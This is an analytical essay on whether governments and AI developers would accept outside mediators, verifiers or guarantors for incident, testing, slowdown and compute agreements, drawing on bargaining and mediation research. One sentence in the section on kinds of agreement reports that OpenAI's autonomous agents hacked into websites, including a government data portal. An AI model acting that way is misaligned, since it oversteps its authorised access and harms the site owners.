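# Will AI developers and governments accept third-party mediation of safety and compute agreements?

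## What would a third party do in an AI agreement?

Governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence have begun to discuss agreements about its dangers. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The parties to such an agreement can work it out alone or get help from an outsider, such as a neutral state, an international organisation, a group of experts or a private go-between. Mediation is outside help in reaching an agreement that the parties remain free to refuse. Whether they would accept it depends a good deal on what the outsider would do. A government could easily accept an outsider's offer of a meeting room but refuse to let the outsider count the chips in its data centres, which is much more intrusive.

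The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models of their time. All of them need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers count compute in chips or in operations performed, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

### What counts as mediation

The usual definition of mediation comes from the political scientist Jacob Bercovitch and his co-authors, and it requires the parties' consent. *Negotiation or Mediation?* (Bercovitch and Jackson, 2001) treats mediation as an extension of negotiation in which the parties to a dispute seek or accept help from someone not directly involved in it, and nobody invokes the authority of the law. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) likewise says that a third party assists the others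 "with their consent" to prevent, manage or resolve a conflict.

*The Challenge of Forging Consent to UN Mediation Processes* (2021), an article on the UN's efforts in Syria, defines consent as willingness to take part with the intention of exploring a negotiated settlement. Attendance alone does not meet this definition. Some parties join under outside pressure, to gain recognition or to play for time, and their attendance is little guide to what they would sign. Consent can also be partial or temporary. A party may initially agree to discuss only certain issues, and a government might accept a third party's help with incident reports for years before giving it access to a data centre. One side may accept a mediator while the other holds out. The United Nations warns that a party can withdraw its consent later, especially when factions inside it disagree.

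These definitions come from research on armed conflict, and the United States and China are not at war over AI. The definitions still apply reasonably well because they depend on how the outsider got its role, but the statistical findings from wars are less reliable when applied to AI agreements.

In direct negotiation, the parties exchange proposals without a mediator. In arbitration, an outsider makes a binding decision. Bercovitch and Lee, writing in the *International Journal of Peace Studies*, add that most disputants would never accept mediation if it bound them to an outcome. An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard and reports the result, but need not help anyone agree on the standard. Under regulation, a state makes rules that a company must obey whether or not it agrees to them. One organisation could fill several of these roles. For example, a laboratory that tests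 a model because a statute requires it is serving a regulator. If it runs the same test because two rival companies agreed to it, it is acting as a third party that they chose.

### Five roles, from host to guarantor

Strictly speaking, mediation ends when the parties reach an agreement or fail to. The United Nations accepts that it may continue after the signing, but says others may be better placed to help implement the agreement. "Broker" is a convenient broader term for any outsider that acts as an intermediary between the parties, before or after they sign.

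Hosting is the third-party role that asks the least of the parties. A host gives rivals a place, a date and a respectable reason to be in the same building, and it doesn't need to learn what they tell each other. The United Nations did this in Geneva in 2026 with its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) is a conversation with R. David Edelman from the sidelines of that conference, and it covers, among other subjects, the prospects for renewed talks between the governments themselves. Edelman has spent seven years in a track-two dialogue on AI and national security (talks between unofficial experts from rival countries, often with their governments' knowledge).

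A third party could act as a messenger, carrying what the parties cannot or will not tell each other directly. Both would have to trust it to repeat messages accurately and keep them confidential. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, was writing about a direct hotline between the United States and China. He thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. A neutral government with good channels to both could serve the same purpose as a hotline, passing on the denial along with evidence that the sender would rather not give its rival directly.

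A third party can also act as a drafter and propose wording, which the incident channel needs. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in comments for the same article whether the channel's text defines an "incident" at all, and offered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as candidates. Each government has reason to want a definition that covers the other's accidents but excludes its own. A panel of outside engineers could write a definition for both to amend. The parties could still refuse it, but they would give up some control over where the negotiation starts.

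A third party is harder to accept when its role includes verification, which means checking whether a party keeps to what it agreed. The verifier has to look at things the party would otherwise keep private, and may report findings the party would rather not hear. For an agreement on safety testing, the verifier could be an embedded evaluator, an outside expert with continuing access inside an AI company to test its models and practices.

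A guarantor promises consequences if a party breaks the agreement. In a hypothetical case, a country whose firms make machines that chip factories need could promise to halt sales to whichever side exceeded an agreed limit on compute. Both sides would then be giving the guarantor control over part of their own supply, which is a lot to ask of a great power.

Bercovitch and Lee describe a similar ladder with three levels of mediation. At the lowest level, a mediator passes messages and clarifies interests. At the middle level, it controls procedure, such as the site, agenda and pace of meetings. At the highest, "directive" level, it makes substantive proposals, promises resources, threatens to withdraw them, or offers to verify compliance. These levels match the five roles only loosely, because a host who also sets the agenda ranks above a messenger on this scale. In their data on international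 conflicts from 1945 to 1995, directive mediation was generally more effective, and the parties' trust in the mediator was particularly important.

Bercovitch and Lee left out every attempt in which a party rejected the offer of mediation, so their finding that forceful mediators succeed applies only to disputants who had already accepted mediation. They also note that a forceful mediator gains control by reducing the parties' freedom to run their own affairs, and that parties who feel too much pressure may reject the proposal or the mediation altogether. A checker or a guarantor would probably do the most to make an AI agreement hold, but these are also the third parties that a government or company has the most reason to keep out.

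### Four kinds of agreement

How a broker could help depends on what the parties agree to. The mildest agreement is a promise to give notice of AI incidents. OpenAI has acknowledged an incident that might call for such notice, in which its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the American and Chinese arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. The arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement. A broker could meet most of the needs of such an agreement by carrying messages and drafting text.

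A third party could also help with shared safety tests. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release. Exchanging methods is easier than putting both sides' models through the same test, because a developer does not want to hand its model to a rival, and whoever wrote a test of knowledge about biological weapons does not want the questions to circulate. A third party trusted by both sides could hold the questions, run the test on each developer's premises and pass on only the result, a service that direct talks cannot easily replace.

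An agreement to slow AI development might delay a release, pause training, or lengthen the gap between models. The difficulty starts before anyone drafts the agreement, because a developer that offers to slow down may only signal to its competitors that it is ready to fall behind. A broker could privately ask each developer what it would need from the others, and disclose the answers only if they matched. The broker would also have to define "slower", because a company that stops training new models but keeps improving the software around an old one has only partly slowed down.

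Limits on compute look more exact, though the unit matters. Take a company with 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and suppose it gets 40 per cent of that speed out of them over 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training run consumes

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

With half the chips, the company would reach the same total in 200 days. A cap on chips therefore slows the company down without stopping it, while a cap on operations rules out a run above a certain size, however long the company waits. An outsider can check the cap on chips by counting hardware, but checking the cap on operations requires knowing what the hardware did, which is more sensitive information.

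Agreed limits of this kind are different from export controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations with China in November 2026. These curbs restrict access to compute, but one side imposes them, so there is no agreement for a third party to support.

Agreements to slow development or cap compute would require parties to give something up, unlike incident notices and shared tests, which let them keep building. Those agreements are where a party would most want proof that its rival was giving up as much. War on the Rocks stresses that the proposed dialogue and channel would not restrain innovation in either country or shift the balance between them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also in The Straits Times, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, the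 near-term roles for third parties are as hosts, messengers and drafters, and most of the work for checkers and guarantors would come from agreements that nobody is close to signing.

### Who the parties would be

Most of the diplomacy is aimed at agreements between two governments. No court can make either government accept a mediator, so mediation depends on the consent of both. Private ownership complicates AI agreements more than it did nuclear ones, because companies own the leading American models and many of the data centres, while states own their missiles. If the US government promised to limit compute, it would then have to make the companies comply.

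The two sides can also be a government and a company, for instance when they negotiate how long official testers get with a model before its release. The company may refuse a proposal, but it is less free to do so than an equal would be, because it knows the government can legislate. A broker could still help, particularly with terms of access that protect trade secrets.

Commercial mediation is the model for agreements between rival companies. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, describes a mediator who helps the parties communicate and look for a settlement but "has no authority to impose a solution". Commercial mediation normally starts from an existing dispute, whereas developers who agreed to slow down together would be making a new bargain. That bargain might fail because a competitor who never joined the talks kept developing AI at full speed. When only some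 of the parties have agreed to mediation, the United Nations advises mediators to judge whether they have "sufficient consent", which includes asking whether those left out could derail the process.

### What counts as evidence of willingness

The strongest evidence that a party won't accept mediation is its refusal of a specific role proposed by a named outsider, but even that is not conclusive. According to the United Nations, parties may reject mediation because they see it as a threat to sovereignty or as outside interference, because they still hope to win by force, or because external players influence them. A government may also decline one messenger but accept another, or never let a third party check compliance but welcome one that hosts talks.

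A stated preference for direct talks is weaker evidence, because it may reflect the situation more than any dislike of outsiders. Bercovitch and Jackson found that states tend to negotiate directly when a conflict is relatively simple and low in intensity and the two sides are about equal in power. Mediation is more common in long, complex and intense disputes between unequal parties. The United States and China are fairly evenly matched, which favours direct talks, though AI is a complex subject. Conduct is weaker evidence still. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one understanding that followed a meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen. Their success in talking directly does not show how they would have responded to a mediator.

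Often no third party is known to have offered mediation, so its absence doesn't show that the parties refused it. Bercovitch and Lee count 295 international conflicts between 1946 and 1995, of which 171 had some form of mediation. The other 124 can't all be counted as refusals, because a mediator has to be available and willing before anyone can turn it away. *Fear of rejection* (Melin, Gartner and Bercovitch, 2013) argues that third parties come forward when the conflict is intense, when an agreement looks likely, or when they have ties to the conflict. Those are not the same circumstances that make the belligerents want help, so the 124 may include governments that would have accepted any offer of mediation. Similarly, if no neutral state has offered to count chips for Washington and Beijing, we can't infer from their not having accepted how they would respond to an offer. Neutral states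 may have kept quiet because they expected a no, but they might have been wrong.

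## When does a party gain by accepting a mediator?

A government or company gains by accepting a mediator if it ends up with more than it could have got without one, after subtracting whatever it gives up to use the mediator. Political scientists and economists worked out most of the theory with wars in mind, where two sides that fail to agree will fight. In AI, the alternative to agreement is usually a race, in which each side builds more capable systems as fast as it can. The theory applies to AI fairly well, as long as both sides lose something by racing and nobody is sure who would win.

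### A bargain over a prize of 100

Fighting destroys things of value, so in principle two rivals could always do better by dividing what they are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why sensible leaders so often fail to do this. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength or determination, and good reason to exaggerate both. Another is that the two sides may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep the bargain. Mediators have a better chance of solving the first problem than the second.

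Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner, and each gives up 10 to race. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from racing. That is A's reservation value, the least it will accept in an agreement. B puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, so its reservation value is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Together they demand 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so they race.

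The two sides can't both be right, because their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.3. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. Kydd recalls in *The Honest Broker* (2005) that the historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed the outbreak of wars on this kind of disagreement about who is stronger, and thought that fighting stops once the two sides' estimates agree.

Now suppose a mediator trusted by both sides shows that A's chance is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. A's demand falls to 50 and B's to 30. Together they now need only 80, so any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than racing. This gap of 20 is the bargaining range, and it equals the combined cost of racing.

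The mediator may have to see some of A's secrets to estimate the odds. If admitting the mediator exposes secrets worth 25 to A, then A needs 50 + 25 = 75 to break even. Adding B's 30 brings the total to 105, so there is again no settlement that both would accept.

Greater losses from racing can make a deal possible without a mediator. If each side loses 20 from racing instead of 10, A demands 50 and B demands 40, which leaves a bargaining range of 10 even though both are still too optimistic.

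| Situation | A's least | B's least | Total | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs, racing costs 10 each | 60 | 50 | 110 | none |
| Both believe the mediator | 50 | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| Both believe the mediator, but A exposes secrets worth 25 | 75 | 30 | 105 | none |
| Original beliefs, racing costs 20 each | 50 | 40 | 90 | 10 |

All four rows follow one rule. Write *a* and *b* for the chances that A and B give themselves, and *d* for the cost of disclosure. A deal is possible only if

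(*a* + *b* − 1) × 100 + *d* ≤ the two sides' racing costs added together.

In the original case, the left side is 30 and the right side is 20. A mediator who is believed reduces the 30 to zero but introduces a loss of *d*.

### Who would let the mediator in?

Two sincere optimists should both welcome a mediator, because each expects the mediator to confirm its estimate. If the mediator confirmed A's estimate of 0.7, B's demand would fall to 20 and A could hope for as much as 80. B reasons the same way from its own estimate of 0.6. In the example the mediator disappoints both, but neither knows that when deciding whether to accept mediation.

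A party that is bluffing can lose by accepting an accurate mediator. Suppose A privately knows that its chance is 0.6 but has convinced B that it is 0.7. B will then settle for 20 instead of 30, so A can ask for up to 80 instead of 70. A could lose that extra 10 if a mediator corrects B's estimate. This incentive to bluff is also why the two rivals can't simply tell each other the truth, since B knows that A would claim 0.7 either way.

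Even an honest party may have reason to refuse a mediator, because it can lose by disclosing its secrets. In the example, the agreement saves A and B 20 between them, but A loses 25 by admitting the mediator. B couldn't cover that loss even if it gave A the whole saving (assuming B gets no use out of the secrets itself). A also has to weigh the loss before admitting the mediator. Once the secrets are out, A can't recover the 25 and would settle for 50 again. B knows this, so it has little reason to compensate A afterwards. A could insist on fixing the compensation beforehand, but that is awkward when the purpose of the mediator's visit is to find out what the terms should be.

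Whether a deal remains possible depends on how much the mediator exposes. If the mediator leaked secrets worth only 15, A would need 65 and the total would be 95, leaving a range of 5. This is why a government might accept a host but refuse an inspector in its data centres, who could expose far more. Outsiders can't tell from a refusal alone whether the government is protecting real secrets or a bluff.

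### Why a friend may be easier to believe

So far we have assumed that A and B believe the mediator. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a mediator has to be biased to do one common task, which is persuading one side to make a concession by warning it that the other side will otherwise fight. Many practitioners, by contrast, think that parties believe neutral mediators most readily.

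In his model, one side is content with things as they are and must decide how much to concede to a rival. It doesn't know how much a fight would hurt the rival, so it can't tell whether the rival would fight. A mediator with some information about this advises the first side. If the mediator says the rival will fight, the first side offers more and the risk of conflict falls, while saying the rival will probably back down has the opposite effect. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always say the rival will fight, whatever it has learned. The first side can work this out, so it ignores the advice.

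A mediator can be strongly tempted to lie. In Kydd's illustration, the rival has a 50 per cent chance of being willing to fight over the status quo, and the mediator's information is right 60 per cent of the time. When the mediator has learned that the rival will probably back down, putting Kydd's values into his formulas gives a 20 per cent chance of conflict if the mediator tells the truth and about 3 per cent if it lies.

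A mediator in that position will tell the truth only if it cares about how much the listener gives away. With the same numerical values, a mediator who would lose as much from a conflict as the listener must care at least 0.78 times as much as the listener does about what is given away, but no more than about 1.38 times as much. Above that upper limit, the mediator would be "more royalist than the king", as Kydd puts it, and would advise against conceding anything even when a concession was wise. If the mediator would lose only half as much from a conflict as the listener, both limits halve, so a mediator with less to lose from a conflict needs less bias.

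Kydd compares two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to convince Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but his sympathies lay with Britain, and General Galtieri replied that the British wouldn't fight. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning of a NATO ground invasion, and the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms. Russia had sided with Serbia, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the threat. Two cases can't settle much, though. NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks, so Milosevic had other reasons to give in, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia's preferences had already moved away from Milosevic's.

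The argument also makes the odd prediction that a biased mediator succeeds by getting concessions from the side it favours. Kydd cites a study by Christopher Gelpi of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which challengers did worse if they were allied to the mediator. Kydd concedes that many of those mediators were great powers, which may have bribed or threatened their allies, so the result doesn't show that honest advice persuaded the allies. The other side may still object to a mediator that openly favours its rival. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper on how disputants choose mediators, concludes that when the sides know little about each other, they will accept a biased mediator as long as the bias isn't too strong.

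Suitable mediators are also hard to find, because they must favour one side and know a lot about the other. Haig could judge British intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, but Argentina distrusted him for the same reason. A mediator of an AI agreement could face the same difficulty. If Washington wanted to convince Beijing that the United States would never accept a one-sided limit on compute, a friend of China could say so more convincingly than an American ally, but may not know what Washington would accept.

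### Vouching for good faith

Convincing one party that the other is honest is a different task from convincing it that the other is strong. An agreement to slow down would need assurance of honesty, because a party that slows down alone falls behind. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that the mediator suited to this task is close to the opposite of the one in his earlier argument.

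Suppose a pact is worth 10 to each side if both comply. A side that complies while the other cheats loses 30, a side that cheats alone gains 5, and if both cheat, neither gains or loses anything. Each side prefers to comply if the other does, since 10 is more than 5. But complying is the better choice only for a side that thinks the probability of the other complying is at least 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If each puts it at 70 per cent, the pact fails, even though each would comply if it were sure the other would. A mediator who could raise both estimates to 90 per cent would make complying the better choice for each side.

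Parties can't rely on a mediator that only wants an agreement, because it would vouch for everybody, or on a biased one, because it would vouch for the side it favors. In Kydd's model, if the parties deal with the mediator only once, both will believe it only if it would rather see no agreement than see either of them cheated. Such a mediator usually has its own reasons to want a moderate outcome, and doesn't fear a breakdown so much that it would lie to prevent one.

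This standard is demanding, and real mediators don't always seem to meet it. Kydd discusses George Mitchell, the former US senator who chaired the talks in Northern Ireland and told the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Taken literally, that would give the parties little reason to believe him when he vouched for anyone's good faith. Yet his talks produced the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Perhaps the parties didn't take him literally, or perhaps he helped mostly in other ways, such as running the meetings.

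Reputation can make up for a limited amount of bias, because a mediator who hopes for further work loses it by vouching for a party that then cheats. Kydd contrasts President Clinton at Camp David in 2000 with United Nations officials and the Scandinavian countries, which mediate repeatedly. Clinton stood to gain enormously from a single success and was unlikely to get another such chance. By the same reasoning, an institute that expects to test AI models for many years has more to lose from a false assurance than the organizer of a single summit.

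### What a go-between can learn

Kydd's mediators start with some information. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, consider a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it. They conclude that it adds nothing to direct talks, because a party that would bluff to its rival will also bluff to the mediator.

In their example, scaled here to a prize of 100, Country 1 makes a single offer, and Country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War would cost Country 1 10 and Country 2 either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only Country 2 knows which. Country 1 can ask for 10 more than its average winnings from a war before costs, which Country 2 will certainly accept, or for 50 more, which Country 2 will accept only if war would cost it 50. If Country 2 refuses, Country 1 fights and ends up, on average, 10 below those winnings. Asking for 50 more therefore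 brings an average of (50 − 10) ÷ 2 = 20 more, which is better than a certain 10, so Country 1 makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war.

An honest message could prevent the war, but if Country 2's cost of war is 50, it saves 40 by pretending that the cost is 10. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator who will pass the message on. If the mediator won't pass it on, Country 2 can safely tell the truth, but then Country 1 learns nothing. Fey and Ramsay prove that in a wide class of negotiations, a mediator with no information of its own can't help the parties achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking directly. These are negotiations in which either side can refuse any settlement and the secrets concern each side's own costs or determination.

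A mediator is more useful when it has its own sources of information. In 1990 the American envoy Robert Gates took findings from US intelligence and war games to the leaders of India and Pakistan to convince them that neither would gain from a war. Fey and Ramsay also report Burcu Savun's estimates that the probability of success rises from 1.4 per cent for mediators with no independent information to 39.7 per cent for those with a lot of it. But Savun measured information by a mediator's diplomatic missions, trade and alliances with the parties, which also give it influence, so the figures probably overstate the effect of information alone. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984 and found that mediators without independent information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

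Unlike a messenger, some mediators can change what the parties stand to gain. In the example with A and B, the original demands exceeded the prize by 10, so a mediator who added aid or trade worth 12 to the deal would close the gap without changing anyone's beliefs. Fey and Ramsay describe an experiment in which 212 students at the University of Maryland played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could offer rewards and threaten punishments improved the students' results, but mediators who only relayed messages may have made them worse.

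All this assumes that the rivals can talk to each other. If their leaders can't risk being seen together, even a mediator with no information of its own can help by carrying messages. The United States and China do talk, so by this reasoning a neutral state that only carried messages about AI would add little. A laboratory with its own measurements of both sides' models would be more valuable.

### Proposals without the power to enforce them

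In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) are more optimistic about mediators who know only what the parties tell them. In their model, each side is secretly strong or weak. A side's strength affects its rival's chances in a conflict as well as its own, whereas the costs in Fey and Ramsay's model matter only to the side that bears them. The mediator hears each side in private and then proposes a division that either can reject. This mediator can prevent conflict as often as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

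A worked case shows how. Take a prize of 100, of which a conflict destroys 20, and let each side be strong with probability 0.4. A strong side that fights a weak one gets 60 and leaves it 20, and evenly matched sides get 40 each. A strong side that knows nothing about its rival expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 from fighting, so it would turn down an equal split. Solving the equations of Hörner and colleagues for these numbers gives the mediator's best plan:

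- If both sides say they are weak, it proposes 50 each.
- If only one says it is strong, it proposes 60 for that side and 40 for the other three times out of four, and otherwise 50 each.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes 50 each with a probability of 37.5 per cent, and otherwise walks out and lets them fight.

Under this plan, a strong side that receives a proposal of 50 can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong. Each is equally likely, so fighting would bring 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 on average, and the strong side may as well accept. Conflict then breaks out in 10 per cent of cases. If the sides instead announce their strength to each other openly, conflict breaks out in at least about 13 per cent of cases in the simple form of direct talks that the paper studies. Confidentiality accounts for the difference, because a weak side is more willing to admit its weakness to someone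 who may not pass it on.

The plan works only if the mediator actually walks out. If the mediator always kept looking for a settlement, every weak side would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. That is a serious limitation, since few convenors want to be remembered for ending negotiations.

Whether a mediator can help therefore depends a lot on what the rivals are hiding. A and B disagreed about their odds, so a trusted and discreet mediator might help them even if it began with no information of its own. In an AI race, a country's odds depend on how many chips it has and how good its unreleased models are. Its determination is how much hardship its government would accept to stay ahead, and a mediator probably knows no more about that than the rival does.

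### Promises that may not hold

Rivals who agree on the odds and the terms can still fail to reach a deal if one of them would later gain by breaking it. This is the commitment problem. Suppose A and B both accept that A's chance of winning is 0.6 and provisionally settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. If B stops racing while A secretly continues, A's chance might rise to 0.9, which is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to A. B would then expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from rejoining the race. B can foresee this, so it turns down the 40 and races now, which gives it an expected 30. More information about the odds wouldn't help, because both sides already agree on them.

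A third party that checks compliance could help. Suppose that if it catches A cheating, the two return to the original race, which is worth 50 to A. A then keeps its promise only if the checker would catch it at least two times in three, because at that rate cheating is worth 80 × 1/3 + 50 × 2/3 = 60 on average, the same as complying. If a guarantor also imposed a penalty of 20, a detection rate of 40 per cent would be enough. But catching more cheating usually means looking at more of A's work, so an inspection thorough enough to satisfy B may require more disclosure than A will accept.

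The balance of power can also shift without any cheating. If a discovery later raised A's chance of winning to 0.8, racing would be worth 70 to A, more than the 60 it had agreed to. So B might doubt from the start that A would keep to the deal. This worry is likely to be common in AI, where one technical advance could change the odds within months.

Kydd cites Barbara Walter's argument that many civil wars are hard to end because each side, particularly rebels who must disarm, fears exploitation after the peace. Walter also found that governments and rebels were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than on their own. The mediators may not have caused the difference, since they may choose the wars that look easiest to settle.

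### When racing hurts both sides

The political scientist I. William Zartman thought that the parties' suffering largely determines when they will accept help. In a mutually hurting stalemate, both sides suffer from a deadlock that neither expects to escape by winning. In his view, even if a war is ruinous by any outside measure, the moment isn't ripe for mediation until the leaders on both sides see it as ruinous and think that talks might offer a way out.

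The bargaining model partly supports Zartman's view. When A and B each lost 20 by racing, a range of 10 opened even though neither had become more realistic. In the model, though, the size of the range depends on their total loss, not on how it is split. If A lost 30 and B only 10, their demands would be 40 and 50, which leaves the same range of 10. A would simply get worse terms, between 40 and 50 instead of between 50 and 60. Zartman would probably not expect talks in that case, because B isn't suffering much and may prefer to wait.

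A costly race doesn't always make a mediator more welcome either. When racing costs each side 20, A and B can strike a deal directly, so A has no good reason to expose secrets worth 25 to get a mediator's help. They may still need someone to tell them a deal is possible, since each hides the least it would accept. A host or a discreet messenger could do that at a much lower cost than an inspector.

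The usual objection to Zartman's idea is that a hurting stalemate is easiest to identify afterwards. Observers conclude that both parties were hurting enough if they settle and that they weren't yet hurting enough if they fight on, so no outcome could count against the theory. Its defenders can answer by looking for signs that come before the talks, such as rising losses or leaders who admit in private that they can't win.

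Such signs are hard to read in a race. A developer that spends heavily on chips may be hurt by the expense, or it may think the money well spent because it expects to win. A serious accident could make racing more harmful to everyone, or it could persuade each side that it must get ahead before the other has a worse accident. To apply the idea to AI fairly, someone would have to say in advance which losses should bring the rivals to a mediator, and accept that the prediction had failed if those losses occurred and the race continued.

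## How often are offers of mediation refused, and by whom?

Melin and colleagues report that the circumstances that attract offers of mediation (intense fighting, a good prospect of agreement and a third party's ties to the conflict) also make disputants more likely to refuse. A good prospect of agreement may have this effect because, according to bargaining theory, two sides already close to a deal can often finish it themselves and so gain little from a mediator. In *When Do They Say Yes?*, Greig and Regan (2008) found a similar mismatch in civil wars. Offers depended heavily on the third party's own interests in the country and its historical ties to it, whereas other conditions led the warring parties to accept.

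This mismatch matters because most data sets record the mediations that took place and leave out the offers that failed, so researchers cannot calculate refusal rates from them. Suppose outsiders offer mediation in 80 of 100 intense conflicts, and the parties accept half the offers. In 100 milder conflicts, outsiders offer it in only 20, and the parties accept 80 per cent. Mediation then takes place in 40 of the intense conflicts and 16 of the milder ones. Someone who saw only those totals would conclude that intense fighting makes parties welcome a mediator, even though they refuse 50 per cent of offers in intense conflicts and 20 per cent in milder ones.

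### How often mediation takes place

Of the 295 international disputes in Bercovitch and Jackson's data, 124 had no mediation. The two sides negotiated directly in 49 of these, and there was no formal attempt at a settlement in the other 75. Another 121 disputes had both direct negotiation and mediation, so parties that talk directly at one stage may well use a mediator at another.

Older counts vary widely, partly because they cover different things. Bercovitch and Jackson cite Holsti, who found that 9 of 131 attempts to settle conflicts between 1919 and 1965 were mediation (7 per cent), but who put referrals to international organisations in a separate category. They also cite Butterworth, who found that a third party of some kind was involved in 255 of 310 disputes between 1945 and 1974 (82 per cent).

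The figures for civil wars are lower because researchers count each year of a war separately. Clayton (2013), in *Relative rebel strength and the onset and outcome of civil war mediation*, divided about 320 civil conflicts between 1946 and 2004 into 1,520 conflict-years, each with more than 25 battle deaths. Mediation began in 236 of them (about 15 per cent). It became much more common after the Cold War, beginning in 120 of 1,112 conflict-years up to 1992 (11 per cent) and in 106 of 412 from 1993 to 2003 (26 per cent), according to Clayton and Gleditsch's *Will We See Helping Hands?* (2014). Governments may have become more willing to accept mediation, or more outsiders may have offered it, but we can't tell which from these totals.

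*Blueprints and Blind Spots* (2026), a review of research on mediation, draws on 395 academic articles published since 1966. But few researchers have studied how parties in civil wars respond to offers of mediation, according to *The influence of colonial history on the acceptance of third-party mediation* (Branchereau, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that repeats Greig and Regan's analysis of wars between 1945 and 1999.

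### Governments usually hold the veto

In civil wars, the government is usually the party that refuses mediation. Clayton argues that rebels rarely turn it down because it gives them recognition as a political force, which they find hard to win by fighting. The government already has that recognition, and by accepting a mediator it raises the rebels' standing, admits that it can't control its own territory and gives up some control over the outcome. Clayton bases this on the parties' incentives and on individual cases, since his data don't record who refused. He mentions a rebel group in Zaire that blocked mediation, but considers such cases exceptionally rare.

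Governments may also resist mediation to show resolve, because a concession to one group could encourage others to rebel. Greig and Keels (2019) made this argument in *Reputation and the occurrence and success of mediation in civil wars* and tested it on all mediation in civil conflicts from 1990 to 2008. They expected mediation to be rarer in states with many ethnic groups, especially those that excluded many of the groups from politics. Mediation was less likely where the state excluded many groups, but more likely where there were simply many groups.

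When the state excluded many groups, mediated talks were more likely to end in a settlement. Perhaps such governments accept a mediator only when they badly need a deal, so the few that do accept are unusually ready to sign.

Clayton found that mediation was much less likely when the government was fighting another rebel group at the same time, which gives the reputation argument some further support. But mediators might also avoid a country with several wars, so the evidence that governments refuse mediation for the sake of their reputation is moderate at best.

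### The balance of power

Governments are more likely to enter mediation with rebels who can match them. In Clayton's data, mediation began in 13 per cent of conflict-years when the rebels were weaker than the state, 31 per cent when the two were evenly matched, and 43 per cent when the rebels were stronger. Other differences between the wars explain part of this. In Clayton's model, which controls for several of them, including the intensity and length of the war and any recent mediation, weak rebels have a 3 per cent chance of entering mediation and evenly matched rebels have a 12 per cent chance.

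The result depends on how Clayton measures rebel strength. His main measure combines the rebels' leadership, their ability to recruit and buy arms, their fighting capacity and the territory they hold. When he used only troop numbers, or only the distance from the capital to where the fighting started, the effect ran in the same direction but was too uncertain to rule out chance. Clayton suggests that organisation may matter in addition to military force, because rebels with clear leaders and a political wing are better able to negotiate.

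Bercovitch and Jackson seem to disagree, since they associate mediation with unequal parties. The table gives the percentage of the roughly 3,000 negotiation or mediation attempts in their data that involved a mediator.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power gap between the parties | 57.5 | 66.4 | 60.8 |
| Divisions within the parties | 55.1 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| Deaths (up to 500; 1,001 to 5,000; over 10,000) | 45.2 | 50.0 | 69.9 |

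The effect of the power gap is small and uneven, with mediation most common at the middle level. A few long wars also strongly influence these figures, and the Yugoslav conflict alone supplied 190 of the 1,858 attempts at mediation. The percentages don't adjust for other differences between the disputes, so if unequal parties also fought bloodier wars, the figures for power would partly reflect the number of deaths.

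The two studies also measure different things: Clayton looks at whether mediation began in a given year, while Bercovitch and Jackson look at whether parties that held talks of some kind used a mediator. Both could be right if governments seldom talk to weak rebels but prefer to use a mediator when they do. The evidence that mediation is more common with stronger rebels is therefore fairly good, but the evidence on power gaps between states is weak.

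### The cost of carrying on

In Bercovitch and Jackson's figures, mediation's share rises much more steadily with deaths, from 45 per cent in the least deadly disputes to 70 per cent in the deadliest. Civil wars with more than 1,000 deaths a year had more mediation in all four versions of Clayton's model, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

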